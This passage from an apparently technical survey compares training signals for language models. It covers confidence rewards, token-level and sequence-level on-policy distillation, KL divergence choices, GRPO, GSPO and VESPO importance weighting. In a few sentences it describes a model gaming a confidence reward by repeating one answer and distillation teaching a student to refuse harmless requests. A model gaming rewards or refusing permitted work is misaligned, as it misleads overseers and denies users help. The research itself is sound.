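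Zhou and colleagues also found that confidence depends on the kind of token. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting had higher average confidence than words, and the later pieces of a long word had higher confidence than the first. A length-averaged reward can therefore rise just because a response contains more symbols and fewer words. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues saw responses shrink even though they had divided the reward by length, since a boxed number with almost no explanation consists mainly of the kinds of token with the highest confidence.

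For four of the five models, confidence in the answer tokens alone separated right from wrong responses better than confidence in the reasoning did. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens. Rewarding only the answer tokens would use the most informative part of the signal but leave the reasoning unsupervised, as majority voting does. The model could again raise its reward by giving the same answer to every question.

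## Learning from a teacher: scoring each token or the whole response

A model can't use its own confidence to correct a mistake that it makes confidently, but a stronger model can correct it. In distillation, a student model trains to match the probabilities of a teacher, which is usually larger or better trained. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and training lowers the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. This gives feedback on every token, whereas a check of the final answer gives one number per response. A developer still has to choose whether a token's update should depend only on the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities at that token or also on the gaps at later tokens.

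### From the teacher's text to the student's

Early work on distilling whole responses, such as Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), trained the student on text the teacher wrote, which amounts to minimising forward KL. As with human text, the prefixes are fixed, so scoring tokens and scoring whole responses give the same gradient. The drawback is exposure bias, because the student never trains on its own prefixes.

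Two methods published in 2024 used text generated by the student instead. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises reverse KL over whole responses. GKD, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, compares the two next-token distributions at each prefix and lets the developer choose the divergence. In 2025, Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab described a method that has become the common one. For each token the student samples, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's and uses the difference as that token's reward, ignoring the rewards of later tokens. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current training pipelines use a token-level method of this kind.

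Reverse KL over whole responses practically requires the student's own samples. Estimating it from the teacher's text requires weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, which can be extremely large or small for long responses. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried this on several pairs of models in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. In one case the estimate was about 10¹¹ nats, while the estimate from the student's samples was 295 nats.

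### One divergence, two gradients

Let π be the student and p the teacher. At step t of a response, the log-ratio

dₜ = ln π(yₜ | prefix) − ln p(yₜ | prefix)

is positive if the student found its token more probable than the teacher did. By the chain rule, the sum of these log-ratios is the log-ratio of the whole response, and its average over the student's responses is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p).

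Write gₜ for the gradient of ln π(yₜ | prefix). Differentiating the average in the same way as for the policy gradient gives

gradient of KL(π ‖ p) = average of (d₁ + … + d_T) × (g₁ + … + g_T).

Many of these products average to zero. Once the prefix is given, all earlier log-ratios are fixed numbers, and gₜ averages to zero over the tokens that the student might choose next. A token's gradient therefore needs only the log-ratios from its own step onward:

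sequence-level gradient = average of Σ gₜ × (dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T)

The common recipe keeps only the immediate term:

token-level gradient = average of Σ gₜ × dₜ

Training moves the student against the gradient, so a token with a positive sum becomes less probable. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proves that each product gₜ × dₜ equals, on average, the gradient of the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. The token-level method therefore matches the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's separately at each prefix the student reaches.

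### Avoiding what the student can't imitate

Suppose a response starts with token a or token b, and the teacher and student both assign each token probability 0.5. After b, the student matches the teacher exactly. After a, the student is too small to imitate how the teacher continues, so the reverse KL of the rest of the response stays at 2 nats however long the student trains.

The token-level signal leaves a at 0.5, because the two models already agree on the first token. The sequence-level signal also counts the 2 nats that follow a. If the student chooses a with probability s, the total is

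s ln(s/0.5) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/0.5) + 2s,

which is lowest when s = e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.12.

| Signal | Probability of a | KL at the first token | KL after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sequence-level | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The student trained at the sequence level rarely chooses *a*, because it writes badly after *a*, even though the teacher chooses *a* half the time. Avoiding *a* makes sense if it starts a proof technique that the student always bungles. But if *a* starts a helpful answer and *b* starts a refusal, the student has learned to refuse.

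Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, call this effect future agreement bias. They prove that the sequence-level gradient at any prefix is the same as a token-level gradient towards an altered teacher:

altered p(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) × exp(−K(v)),

where K(v) is the reverse KL between the two models' continuations after token v. In the example, K is 2 after a and 0 after b, which gives 0.12 again. The factor resembles ζ in sequence sharpening, except that ζ favours tokens with predictable continuations and this one favours tokens after which student and teacher agree.

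If the student can learn to imitate the teacher after a, K shrinks and the preference for b disappears. But while that preference lasts, the student seldom chooses a, so it gets little practice at continuing from it. Strauss and colleagues show how bad this can get with a task in which a model reaches a leaf of a binary tree by turning left or right L times. The teacher almost always turns left, which is correct, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random. The untrained student always chooses at random, so after a wrong first turn its probabilities match the teacher's exactly. With L = 10 and a teacher that errs with probability e⁻¹⁰ per turn, the immediate term favours the correct first turn by 10 nats, while the later terms favour the wrong one by about 39.

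After a single sequence-level update, the student almost always takes the wrong first turn. The number of updates it needs to solve the task grows at least exponentially in L² with the sequence-level signal, and as about L ln L with the token-level signal. The proof uses exact gradients, so noise doesn't cause the difference. A small transformer trained on a tree of depth 15 behaved similarly: it matched the teacher at the last positions before it corrected its first turn.

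The same bias appeared in a more realistic test. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. The student trained at the sequence level refused nearly all of them, while students trained at the token level moved towards the teacher's rate. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student's and teacher's predictions differ little after the first few words. A helpful answer can continue in many ways, and each token adds to the total difference between their predictions.

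The bias can help when a task has several solutions and the student can already follow one of them as the teacher would. The sequence-level signal then quickly raises the probability of starting that way, as Strauss and colleagues demonstrate on an arithmetic task. The token-level signal instead pushes the student towards the method the teacher uses most often, even if that method is harder for the student to learn.

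### Noise and the discount between the two signals

Most developers accept the token-level bias because the sequence-level gradient is much noisier. Fu and colleagues compare the worst cases, assuming that no log-ratio dₜ and no gradient gₜ exceeds a fixed size. For a response of T tokens, the token-level estimate sums T bounded products, so its size grows at most as T and its variance at most as T². The sequence-level estimate multiplies a sum of T log-ratios by a sum of T gradients, so its size can grow as T² and its variance as T⁴. Doubling the length of the response multiplies the token-level variance bound by 4 and the sequence-level variance bound by 16.

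In real training, the variances probably grow more slowly than these bounds allow. If the log-ratios and gradients varied independently from token to token, and a baseline removed the average log-ratio, the token-level variance would grow roughly as T and the sequence-level variance roughly as T². The difference would still be a factor of T, which matters a great deal for responses of several thousand tokens.

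The discount γ shrinks the weight of later rewards, and values between 0 and 1 give a compromise between the token-level signal (γ = 0) and the sequence-level signal (γ = 1). With γ at 0.9, a log-ratio ten steps later counts for 35% of its value, and one a hundred steps later counts for almost nothing. In the example with tokens a and b, any γ above 0 would restore some of the preference for b.

Fu and colleagues tested five values of γ on a toy problem in which a small network moves a point along a line towards one of two targets. With γ at 0, the student reliably learned to move towards the right target. With γ at 1, it often drifted and settled somewhere else. In several runs with γ at 0.75 or 1, the gradient variance stayed at least ten times higher than with small values. The experiment used continuous movements instead of tokens and only three random seeds, so it illustrates the trade-off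 but doesn't establish which γ to use for a language model.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that later log-ratios may also be less reliable. If the student has generated text that the teacher would rarely produce, the teacher's probabilities from that point on may be a poor guide. The sequence-level signal then includes those log-ratios in the score for every earlier token.

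### An unbiased value with a biased gradient

Zhan and colleagues state that token-level KL is an unbiased estimate of sequence-level KL with lower variance, while Fu and colleagues state that token-level distillation is biased. Both claims are right, because the first is about the size of the divergence and the second is about the direction of the update.

By the chain rule for KL, adding up the next-token KLs along responses from the student gives the right value on average:

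KL(π ‖ p) = Σ P(prefix) × K(prefix),

where P is the probability that the student reaches the prefix and K is the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions there. But training changes both factors, so the gradient has two parts:

gradient = Σ P(prefix) × gradient of K(prefix) + Σ K(prefix) × gradient of P(prefix)

Training programs usually treat the sampled prefixes as fixed, which removes the second sum. *GR-OPD* (2026), a paper on assigning credit in distillation, identifies this sum as each token's effect on which prefixes the student visits later. The two entropy rewards differed in the same way, with equal averages but different updates.

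In the example, both ways of measuring the divergence give 1 nat when a has probability 0.5. Lowering that probability to 0.49 would reduce the divergence by about 0.02 nats, entirely through the second sum. A token-level update ignores this effect and doesn't change the first token's probabilities.

It is possible to lower the variance without adding bias. Amini and colleagues extend their KL estimate to the gradient and keep the second sum. The resulting estimate is unbiased, and its expected squared error is never larger than that of the plain sequence-level estimate. They tested it as a KL penalty while training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimate. But the estimate still credits each token with all later disagreement, so much of the noise from long responses remains.

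A developer therefore has two separate choices to make, namely how many tokens to compare at each prefix and whether to count later disagreement.

| Update | Tokens compared at each prefix | Later disagreement | As an estimate of the sequence-level gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common recipe | The sampled one | Left out | Biased |
| Full next-token KL | All | Left out | Biased, less noisy |
| Plain policy gradient | The sampled one | Counted | Unbiased, very noisy |
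| Amini and colleagues | All | Counted | Unbiased, less noisy |

Comparing all tokens also makes better use of the teacher. Zhan and colleagues show that an update based only on sampled tokens doesn't depend on the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student could have chosen but didn't. If the student wrote "therefore", the update doesn't reflect whether the teacher would have preferred "however". But the full comparison requires storing the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position.

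### When the teacher's scores mislead

Fu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Their teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the same model. They looked for the causes of instability in the common recipe and found three problems.

- **Few positive rewards.** Most sampled tokens got a negative reward, so the updates depended heavily on the few tokens with positive ones, including common filler words. Part of this imbalance is inevitable, since the average reward at a prefix is minus the reverse KL there and can't be above zero.
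- **Unreliable scores on the student's prefixes.** The teacher sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens in responses that had already gone wrong. The differences between the two models' log-probabilities also varied more widely late in long responses.
- **Different tokenisation.** Two models can split the same text into different tokens. For example, the student wrote the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, starting with a lone angle bracket, while the teacher expected the bracket and the next two letters as one token. The teacher therefore gave the lone bracket a low probability, although the text was what it would have written.

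Repetition loops show why the teacher's scores become unreliable. In one case, the student fell into a loop and the teacher gave the repeated tokens about the same high probabilities as the student. This is expected, because the teacher is also a language model, and each repetition in the prefix makes the next more probable for it too. If both models give the next repeated token a probability of 0.999, the log-ratio is zero, so the update does nothing to end the loop. In other responses, the teacher favoured further checking after the student had reached its answer, or gave high probabilities to malformed text.

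The sequence-level signal can encourage loops. Zhan and colleagues measured a reverse KL of about 0.2 nats per token between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics. At that rate, 100 tokens of ordinary reasoning add 20 nats of later divergence, while 100 tokens of a loop at 0.001 nats each add 0.1. The sequence-level signal would favour the loop even if the teacher gave its opening a log-probability 15 nats lower than the student did. The token-level signal penalises the opening in full, but does not push the student out of the loop once it has started. Strauss and colleagues suggest that future agreement also explains the repetitive or overly short texts reported in the MiniLLM paper. A text that stops early has no later tokens to add divergence.

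Agreement with the teacher is also an imperfect guide to correctness. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from student models, then checked how often a response with a wrong answer had a lower sequence-level reverse KL than one with a right answer. In mathematics this happened for 22% to 39% of prompts, depending on the models and the test. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, it happened for 60% to 66% of prompts with Qwen models, and a larger teacher didn't help. Length may explain part of this, because the divergence is summed over tokens and shorter responses therefore tend to score lower. Still, a developer can run the same check before training, and should be wary of any teacher whose scores favour wrong responses about as often as right ones.

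### Comparing several tokens: top-K support matching

To make the token-level signal less fragile, Fu and colleagues compare the models on several tokens at each prefix. Their program takes the 32 tokens that the teacher finds most probable, rescales both models' probabilities so that they add up to one within this set, and computes the reverse KL there:

loss at a prefix = Σ π̂(v) ln( π̂(v) / p̂(v) ), over the teacher's top K tokens,

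where the hats mark rescaled probabilities. The update no longer depends on which single token the student happened to draw. They also generate the student's responses with top-p sampling, another name for nucleus sampling, at p = 0.9. This keeps very unlikely tokens out of the prefixes, so the teacher has to judge fewer strange texts. Finally, they can mask special tokens on which the two models' conventions differ, so that these tokens don't affect the update.

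The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests, with one response per problem. In the multi-task run, batches alternated between mathematics and ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks.

| Method | Mathematics only | Multi-task run |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Common recipe | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Common recipe, masked | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Top-K | 41.7 | 41.7 |
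| Top-K, masked | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Teacher | 56.0 | 56.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 19.8% is the rise from 34.8 to 41.7 in the multi-task run. When the models trained only on mathematics, masking special tokens by itself raised the common recipe's score from 36.4 to 40.7, within about a point of the new objective's score. Developers who use the common recipe should therefore check for mismatched tokens before changing the loss.

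Even the effect of masking is uncertain, because about three quarters of it comes from five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The common recipe solved 10.0% of all 30 problems in the single attempt that counts towards its overall score, but 20.4% when Fu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts. Using this better estimate would raise the recipe's overall score from 36.4 to about 38.5.

The main comparison also changes two things at once, since only the top-K runs used top-p sampling during training. An ablation on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem, separates them:

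| Method | Without top-p | With top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Common recipe | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Top-K | 17.7 | 23.6 |

The new objective gains 2 points with the same sampling, but without top-p it does worse than the common recipe. The rescaling is probably part of the reason. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and the student gives them 0.3, 0.195 and 0.505. With K = 2, the rescaled distributions are identical and the loss is zero, even though the student samples the implausible token about half the time. The reverse KL over all three tokens is 1.64 nats. Top-p sampling during training can keep such tokens out of the prefixes, but it doesn't make the student less likely to generate them after training.

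Other details of the set also affect training. Leaving out the rescaling made training collapse quickly, and very small sets made it unstable. Adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's top K raised the average from 41.7 to 42.9 in the mathematics run, but lowered it from 41.7 to 26.9 in the multi-task run, below the untrained student's score. Fu and colleagues don't draw a firm ranking from these results. The better evidence for their method comes from WebShop, an online-shopping task, where it raised the success rate from 50.0% to 57.8%. The student and teacher in that task derive from the same base model, so tokenisation should matter little.

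### Which divergence lowers entropy

On-policy distillation has a reputation for making outputs less varied, and either training on the student's own samples or the usual reverse KL could be responsible. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) varied the two separately, training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems with three larger teachers and measuring the student's entropy on MATH500. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the training text. On-policy sampling raised entropy slightly compared with teacher-written text, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as the effect of the divergence. Each configuration was run only once, though the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

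They also prove why forward KL raises entropy. Multiplying all of a model's token scores by the same number has the same effect as changing the temperature. Once training has converged, a small change of this kind can't reduce the loss. Working out that condition shows that the student's average entropy must equal its average cross-entropy with the teacher, so

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + forward KL from teacher to student,

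with all three averaged over the training prefixes. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up more uncertain than the teacher. Reverse KL gives no such guarantee. It usually lowers entropy, but in a toy model it raised entropy when the teacher was too difficult to imitate.

Lower entropy can be useful if it removes implausible tokens. But reverse KL also makes new tokens hard to learn, because its gradient for each token's score is proportional to the student's own probability for that token. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.001, and there is only one other token. Forward KL raises the right token's score with a gradient of strength 0.899, and reverse KL with only 0.009. Strauss and colleagues confirmed the difference by teaching a student to use Python functions released after the student was. It learned them quickly with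 forward KL or an equal mix of the two divergences, but much more slowly with reverse KL. On tasks the student could already partly do, reverse KL worked as well or better.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question whether the student has to write the training text. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with larger Llama models as teachers. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was sensitive to the learning rate and the source of the text. Forward KL also gave larger gains in pass@k. However, the student's text helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task, so it may be worth the extra computation when the model will be used on problems unlike those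 in training.

The choice of divergence also matters when a student learns from several teachers, such as a mathematics expert and a coding expert. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal student under forward KL takes the arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities for whole responses, while under reverse KL it takes their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose there are two possible answers and an expert gives the right one a probability of 0.99. If a second teacher is uninformed and gives each answer 0.5, the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.75 under forward KL and 0.91 under reverse KL. But if the second teacher gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the student's probability is about 0.50 under forward KL and 0.01 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore preserves expertise better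 when other teachers are uninformed, but is more vulnerable to a teacher that is confidently wrong.

### When the teacher is a copy of the student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. This avoids the need for a stronger model, but if the student loses variety, the teacher can lose it too and pass that loss back to the student. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied a version in which the solution is one of the student's own correct responses. A common type of solution is more likely to appear in the teacher's prompt, and the teacher then gives higher probabilities to responses that resemble it.

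They derive the ideal result of this training with a KL penalty of weight β towards the original model:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( i(y) / (1 + β) ),

where π₀ is the original model and i(y) is the average rise in the log-probability of y when the model sees a correct solution. Suppose one correct response is three times as probable as another, and seeing solutions raises their log-probabilities by 2 and 0.5 nats. With β = 0.5, the common response becomes eight times as probable as the rare one. The ideal result of rewarding correct answers would keep the ratio at three, because both responses get the same reward.

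Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. Self-distillation did well with one attempt per problem, but further attempts solved few additional problems. On a test where some of the easy routes no longer led to a target, it solved no problems. Training on correct answers with GRPO gave more varied paths, but it also lost variety unless the reward explicitly favoured different routes. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again had higher single-attempt accuracy but gained less from further attempts, as its flatter pass@k curve showed.

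Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy in self-distillation collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the latest copy of the student. Using a slowly moving average of past students as the teacher prevented the collapse, as did using a divergence midway between forward and reverse KL. But a model can avoid entropy collapse and still produce similar solutions. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token-level entropy did not show the loss of variety, since a model can vary its wording while always taking the same approach. A developer who plans to draw several responses per question should therefore measure pass@k directly, and count distinct approaches where the task allows it.

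## Rewarding only the outcome: the unit of correction and unreadable reasoning

A teacher's probabilities give feedback on every token, but they also pass on the teacher's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, developers don't need a teacher, because a program can check the final answer or run the code against tests. Training on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The reward applies to the whole response and does not depend on the wording of the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether to correct for outdated samples token by token or response by response. Some models trained with RLVR also write reasoning that people struggle to read, but there is little evidence that this is connected to the unit of correction.

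### What a checked answer rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case of rewarding only the outcome. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without first showing it examples of reasoning. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

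DeepSeek used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question the program samples a group of responses, 16 in this case, and converts each reward R into an advantage A:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, whether or not it helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls working out which tokens contributed to the reward an active area of research.

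Every correct response gets the same reward, however it is written. If training also includes a KL penalty of weight β towards a reference model p, the formula for preference tuning gives an ideal distribution proportional to p(y) exp(R(y)/β). All correct responses are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. With a very small β, the ideal distribution is the reference model's distribution restricted to correct responses. If the reference model is right half the time, each correct response doubles in probability, which lowers its total surprisal by 0.69 nats. If it is right 1% of the time, the surprisal falls by 4.6 nats. A 1,000-token response usually has a surprisal of hundreds of nats, so a model could in principle learn to be right with hardly any change in how it writes.

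Without the penalty, the outcome reward neither favours nor discourages strange text. Every model that always answers correctly earns the maximum, whether it writes clear proofs or nonsense followed by the right number.

### Two meanings of "token-level"

GRPO and a competing method, GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), both give a sequence-level signal, because each token's advantage comes from the outcome of the whole response. Researchers often call GRPO token-level and GSPO sequence-level, but these labels refer to how the two methods correct for stale samples.

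Generating responses is slow, so developers usually generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches. By the last mini-batch, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the responses. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 50% of the time and the current one 60%. A correct response gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a wrong one 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted average reward over the old responses is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which is the accuracy of the current model.

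For a single token, the importance ratio is

rₜ = π(yₜ | prefix) / π_old(yₜ | prefix).

The ratio for a whole response of T tokens is the product of its tokens' ratios, W = r₁ × … × r_T. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by that token's ratio, rₜ. GSPO multiplies every token's gradient by the geometric mean of the ratios, s = W^(1/T).

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.001. The exact correction for the whole response is the product of the ratios, about 2.7, but GSPO uses their geometric mean, which is 1.001. With 5,000 such tokens, the product is 148 and the geometric mean is still 1.001. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, so the two methods give the same weights in this example. They differ when the ratios vary within a response. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.1 and the other half 1/1.1, GRPO uses weights of 1.1 and 0.91, while GSPO uses 1 for every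 token.

Both methods also clip. If a response has a positive advantage and the ratio exceeds an upper limit, or a negative advantage and the ratio falls below a lower limit, the gradient becomes zero. GRPO applies this rule to each token and GSPO to the whole response. (Published formulas don't always agree on what GRPO is. *DeepSeek-R1* prints it with the ratio of whole-response probabilities, while *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) prints the more common version with one ratio per token.)

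When samples come from the current model and the generation and training programs compute the same probabilities, every ratio is 1, so GRPO and GSPO compute the same gradient. The choice between them therefore affects how training handles samples from an older model, not which responses the reward favours.

### The case for correcting whole responses

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team introduce GSPO and argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. They say that importance weights work only when averaged over many samples, whereas GRPO bases each weight on a single token drawn from its next-token distribution. On their account, this adds noise that builds up over long responses and can make the model collapse. They report that returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings often didn't help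 after a collapse.

The argument about single samples isn't convincing as stated, because an importance weight is right on average even with one sample, and a whole response is also a single draw from its distribution. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a clearer fault: GRPO leaves out the ratio of the prefix. The weight for the 500th token should reflect how much more or less often the current model would reach that point than the model that generated the response. In the example above, the first 500 ratios multiply to 1.65, but GRPO uses 1.001. This omission causes a bias that taking a geometric mean doesn't remove.

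Using the full product of the token ratios would remove the bias, but its variance grows exponentially with response length. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. For 1,000-token responses, a weighted batch is about as informative as an unweighted batch two thirds its size. For 10,000-token responses, the fraction falls to about one in 55, so 512 weighted responses are about as informative as nine unweighted ones.

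The experiments support GSPO more strongly than the theory does. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. With each batch split into four mini-batches, GSPO reached higher training accuracy than GRPO for the same compute, and higher scores on AIME 2024 and two programming tests. After each update, about 10% of the experts that the model chose for the same text were different, so a token's ratio could jump even if the probability of the whole response barely changed. GRPO trained normally only with Routing Replay, which reuses the old model's choice of experts when computing the ratios. GSPO didn't need Routing Replay, but this advantage may not extend to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

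GSPO's clipping limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. In the example with 1,000 ratios of 1.001, GRPO would keep every token, while GSPO would discard the entire response if its advantage were positive. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens and still learned faster, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that GRPO's gradients are noisy.

But the benefit may come from discarding those responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing GSPO's importance weights while keeping its clipping. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. This is expected when the limits are as tight as those in the GSPO paper, since a weight of 1.0004 is practically the same as 1. The evidence for GSPO therefore mainly supports clipping whole responses, and shows little about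 whether reweighting them helps.

Lambert gives two reasons for GSPO: token ratios are often numerically unstable, and the correction should match the unit of the reward. Other papers object that GSPO is too coarse. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that one ratio for a whole response obscures the credit due to individual tokens. *HISPO* (2026) makes a similar objection and applies its correction to entropy-based segments of a response. But GRPO's ratios don't show which tokens were useful either, because they measure only how much each token's probability has changed since the old model wrote it. The GSPO paper includes a variant that keeps one ratio per response but allows a different advantage for each token, so a developer can choose the unit for the ratio and the unit for the advantage separately.

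### The token-level objective as an approximation

Later in 2025, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from the same team, gave a more favourable account of token-level correction. They write each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ and expand the product:

W = (1 + δ₁) × … × (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + … + δ_T

The approximation drops every product of two or more of the small quantities δ. Multiplying the right-hand side by the reward and differentiating gives the policy gradient with one ratio per token. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one, and it is accurate when the current model is close enough to the model that generated the samples.

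The longer the response, the closer each token's ratio must be to 1 for the approximation to hold. With every δ at 0.001, the approximation gives 1.10 for 100 tokens, and the exact product is 1.105. For 1,000 tokens it gives 2 instead of 2.7, and for 10,000 tokens it gives 11 instead of about 22,000. Real ratios lie on both sides of 1, so the errors partly cancel. Still, keeping each token's ratio within a fixed range doesn't guarantee a good approximation for long responses.

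The ratios can differ from 1 even without staleness, because developers usually generate responses with faster software than they use for training, and the two programs can compute different probabilities from the same parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, they can even route the same token to different experts. Zheng and colleagues tested both effects on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 4,096 mathematics problems. They used 8-bit arithmetic for generation and 16-bit for training, which made the numerical gap unusually large.

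With fresh samples, the plain policy gradient with token ratios gave the most stable training and the highest scores. Removing the ratios, which here corrected only for the numerical gap, made training collapse quickly. Dividing each response's update by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores. Once each batch was split into two, four or eight mini-batches, training needed both token-level clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable. Stable runs reached similar peak scores with fresh and stale samples.

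The later paper doesn't compare these methods with GSPO, so it can't show which is better. But it shows that token-level correction can train a large mixture-of-experts model stably, which weakens the earlier claim that the token-level objective is ill-posed. The paper also gives evidence against dividing by length, which both GRPO and GSPO do.

### Keeping the whole product: VESPO

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, keep the full product W but limit its influence. They start from the observation that any rule for replacing W with another weight φ(W) is equivalent to drawing the responses from a different distribution Q, proportional to the old model's distribution times φ(W). They then look for a Q that stays close to the old model but leans towards responses that the current model finds more probable, with a cap on the average W to control the variance. The solution, scaled to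 give fresh samples a weight of 1, is

φ(W) = Wᵃ × exp( b(1 − W) ).

The derivation determines the form of this function but not the constants a and b, which Shen and colleagues chose based on performance. They use a = 2 and b = 3 for responses with a positive advantage, and a = 3 and b = 2 for those with a negative one. The table shows the resulting weights.

| Product of ratios, W | Weight, positive advantage | Weight, negative advantage |
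|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.72 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

The response with 1,000 ratios of 1.001 therefore almost stops contributing if its advantage is positive. This resembles clipping, but the weight falls smoothly instead of dropping to zero at a limit. For long responses, VESPO can be stricter than GSPO. VESPO gives practically no weight to a 10,000-token response with every ratio at GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004, because its W is about 55.

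Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with 4 to 64 updates per batch of samples. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The SAPO method limits each token's ratio smoothly.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
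| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

VESPO scored highest at every level and lost only about 8 points between 4 and 64 updates. When Shen and colleagues divided the exponent by response length, training collapsed after about 350 steps. They argue that length normalisation gives long responses too much influence, so the model writes longer and longer text until it fails.

These margins may overstate the benefit. Shen and colleagues ran the other methods with their official settings, which nobody had tuned for very stale samples, and reported the checkpoint with the best average accuracy for each method. VESPO's lead was also smaller on dense models. With 8 updates per batch, it scored 28.3 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against 26.8 for GRPO, and it tied with SAPO at 60.9 on Qwen3-8B-Base. On programming tests, the four methods scored within about 3 points of each other.

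Whether a method corrects tokens or whole responses doesn't determine how well it ranks. SAPO, which works on tokens, beat GSPO at 4 updates per batch but collapsed at 32. In another comparison, at 8 updates, BAPO, a token-level method that adjusts its clipping limits during training, scored 63.6, while TOPR, which corrects whole responses, scored 48.7. How a method handles extreme ratios seems to matter at least as much as whether it computes them per token or per response.

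These experiments show that the form of the correction can determine whether training stays stable when samples are stale. They all measured stability and accuracy, but none measured whether people could read the reasoning. It is therefore only a conjecture that token-level correction makes reasoning unreadable, or that sequence-level correction keeps it readable.

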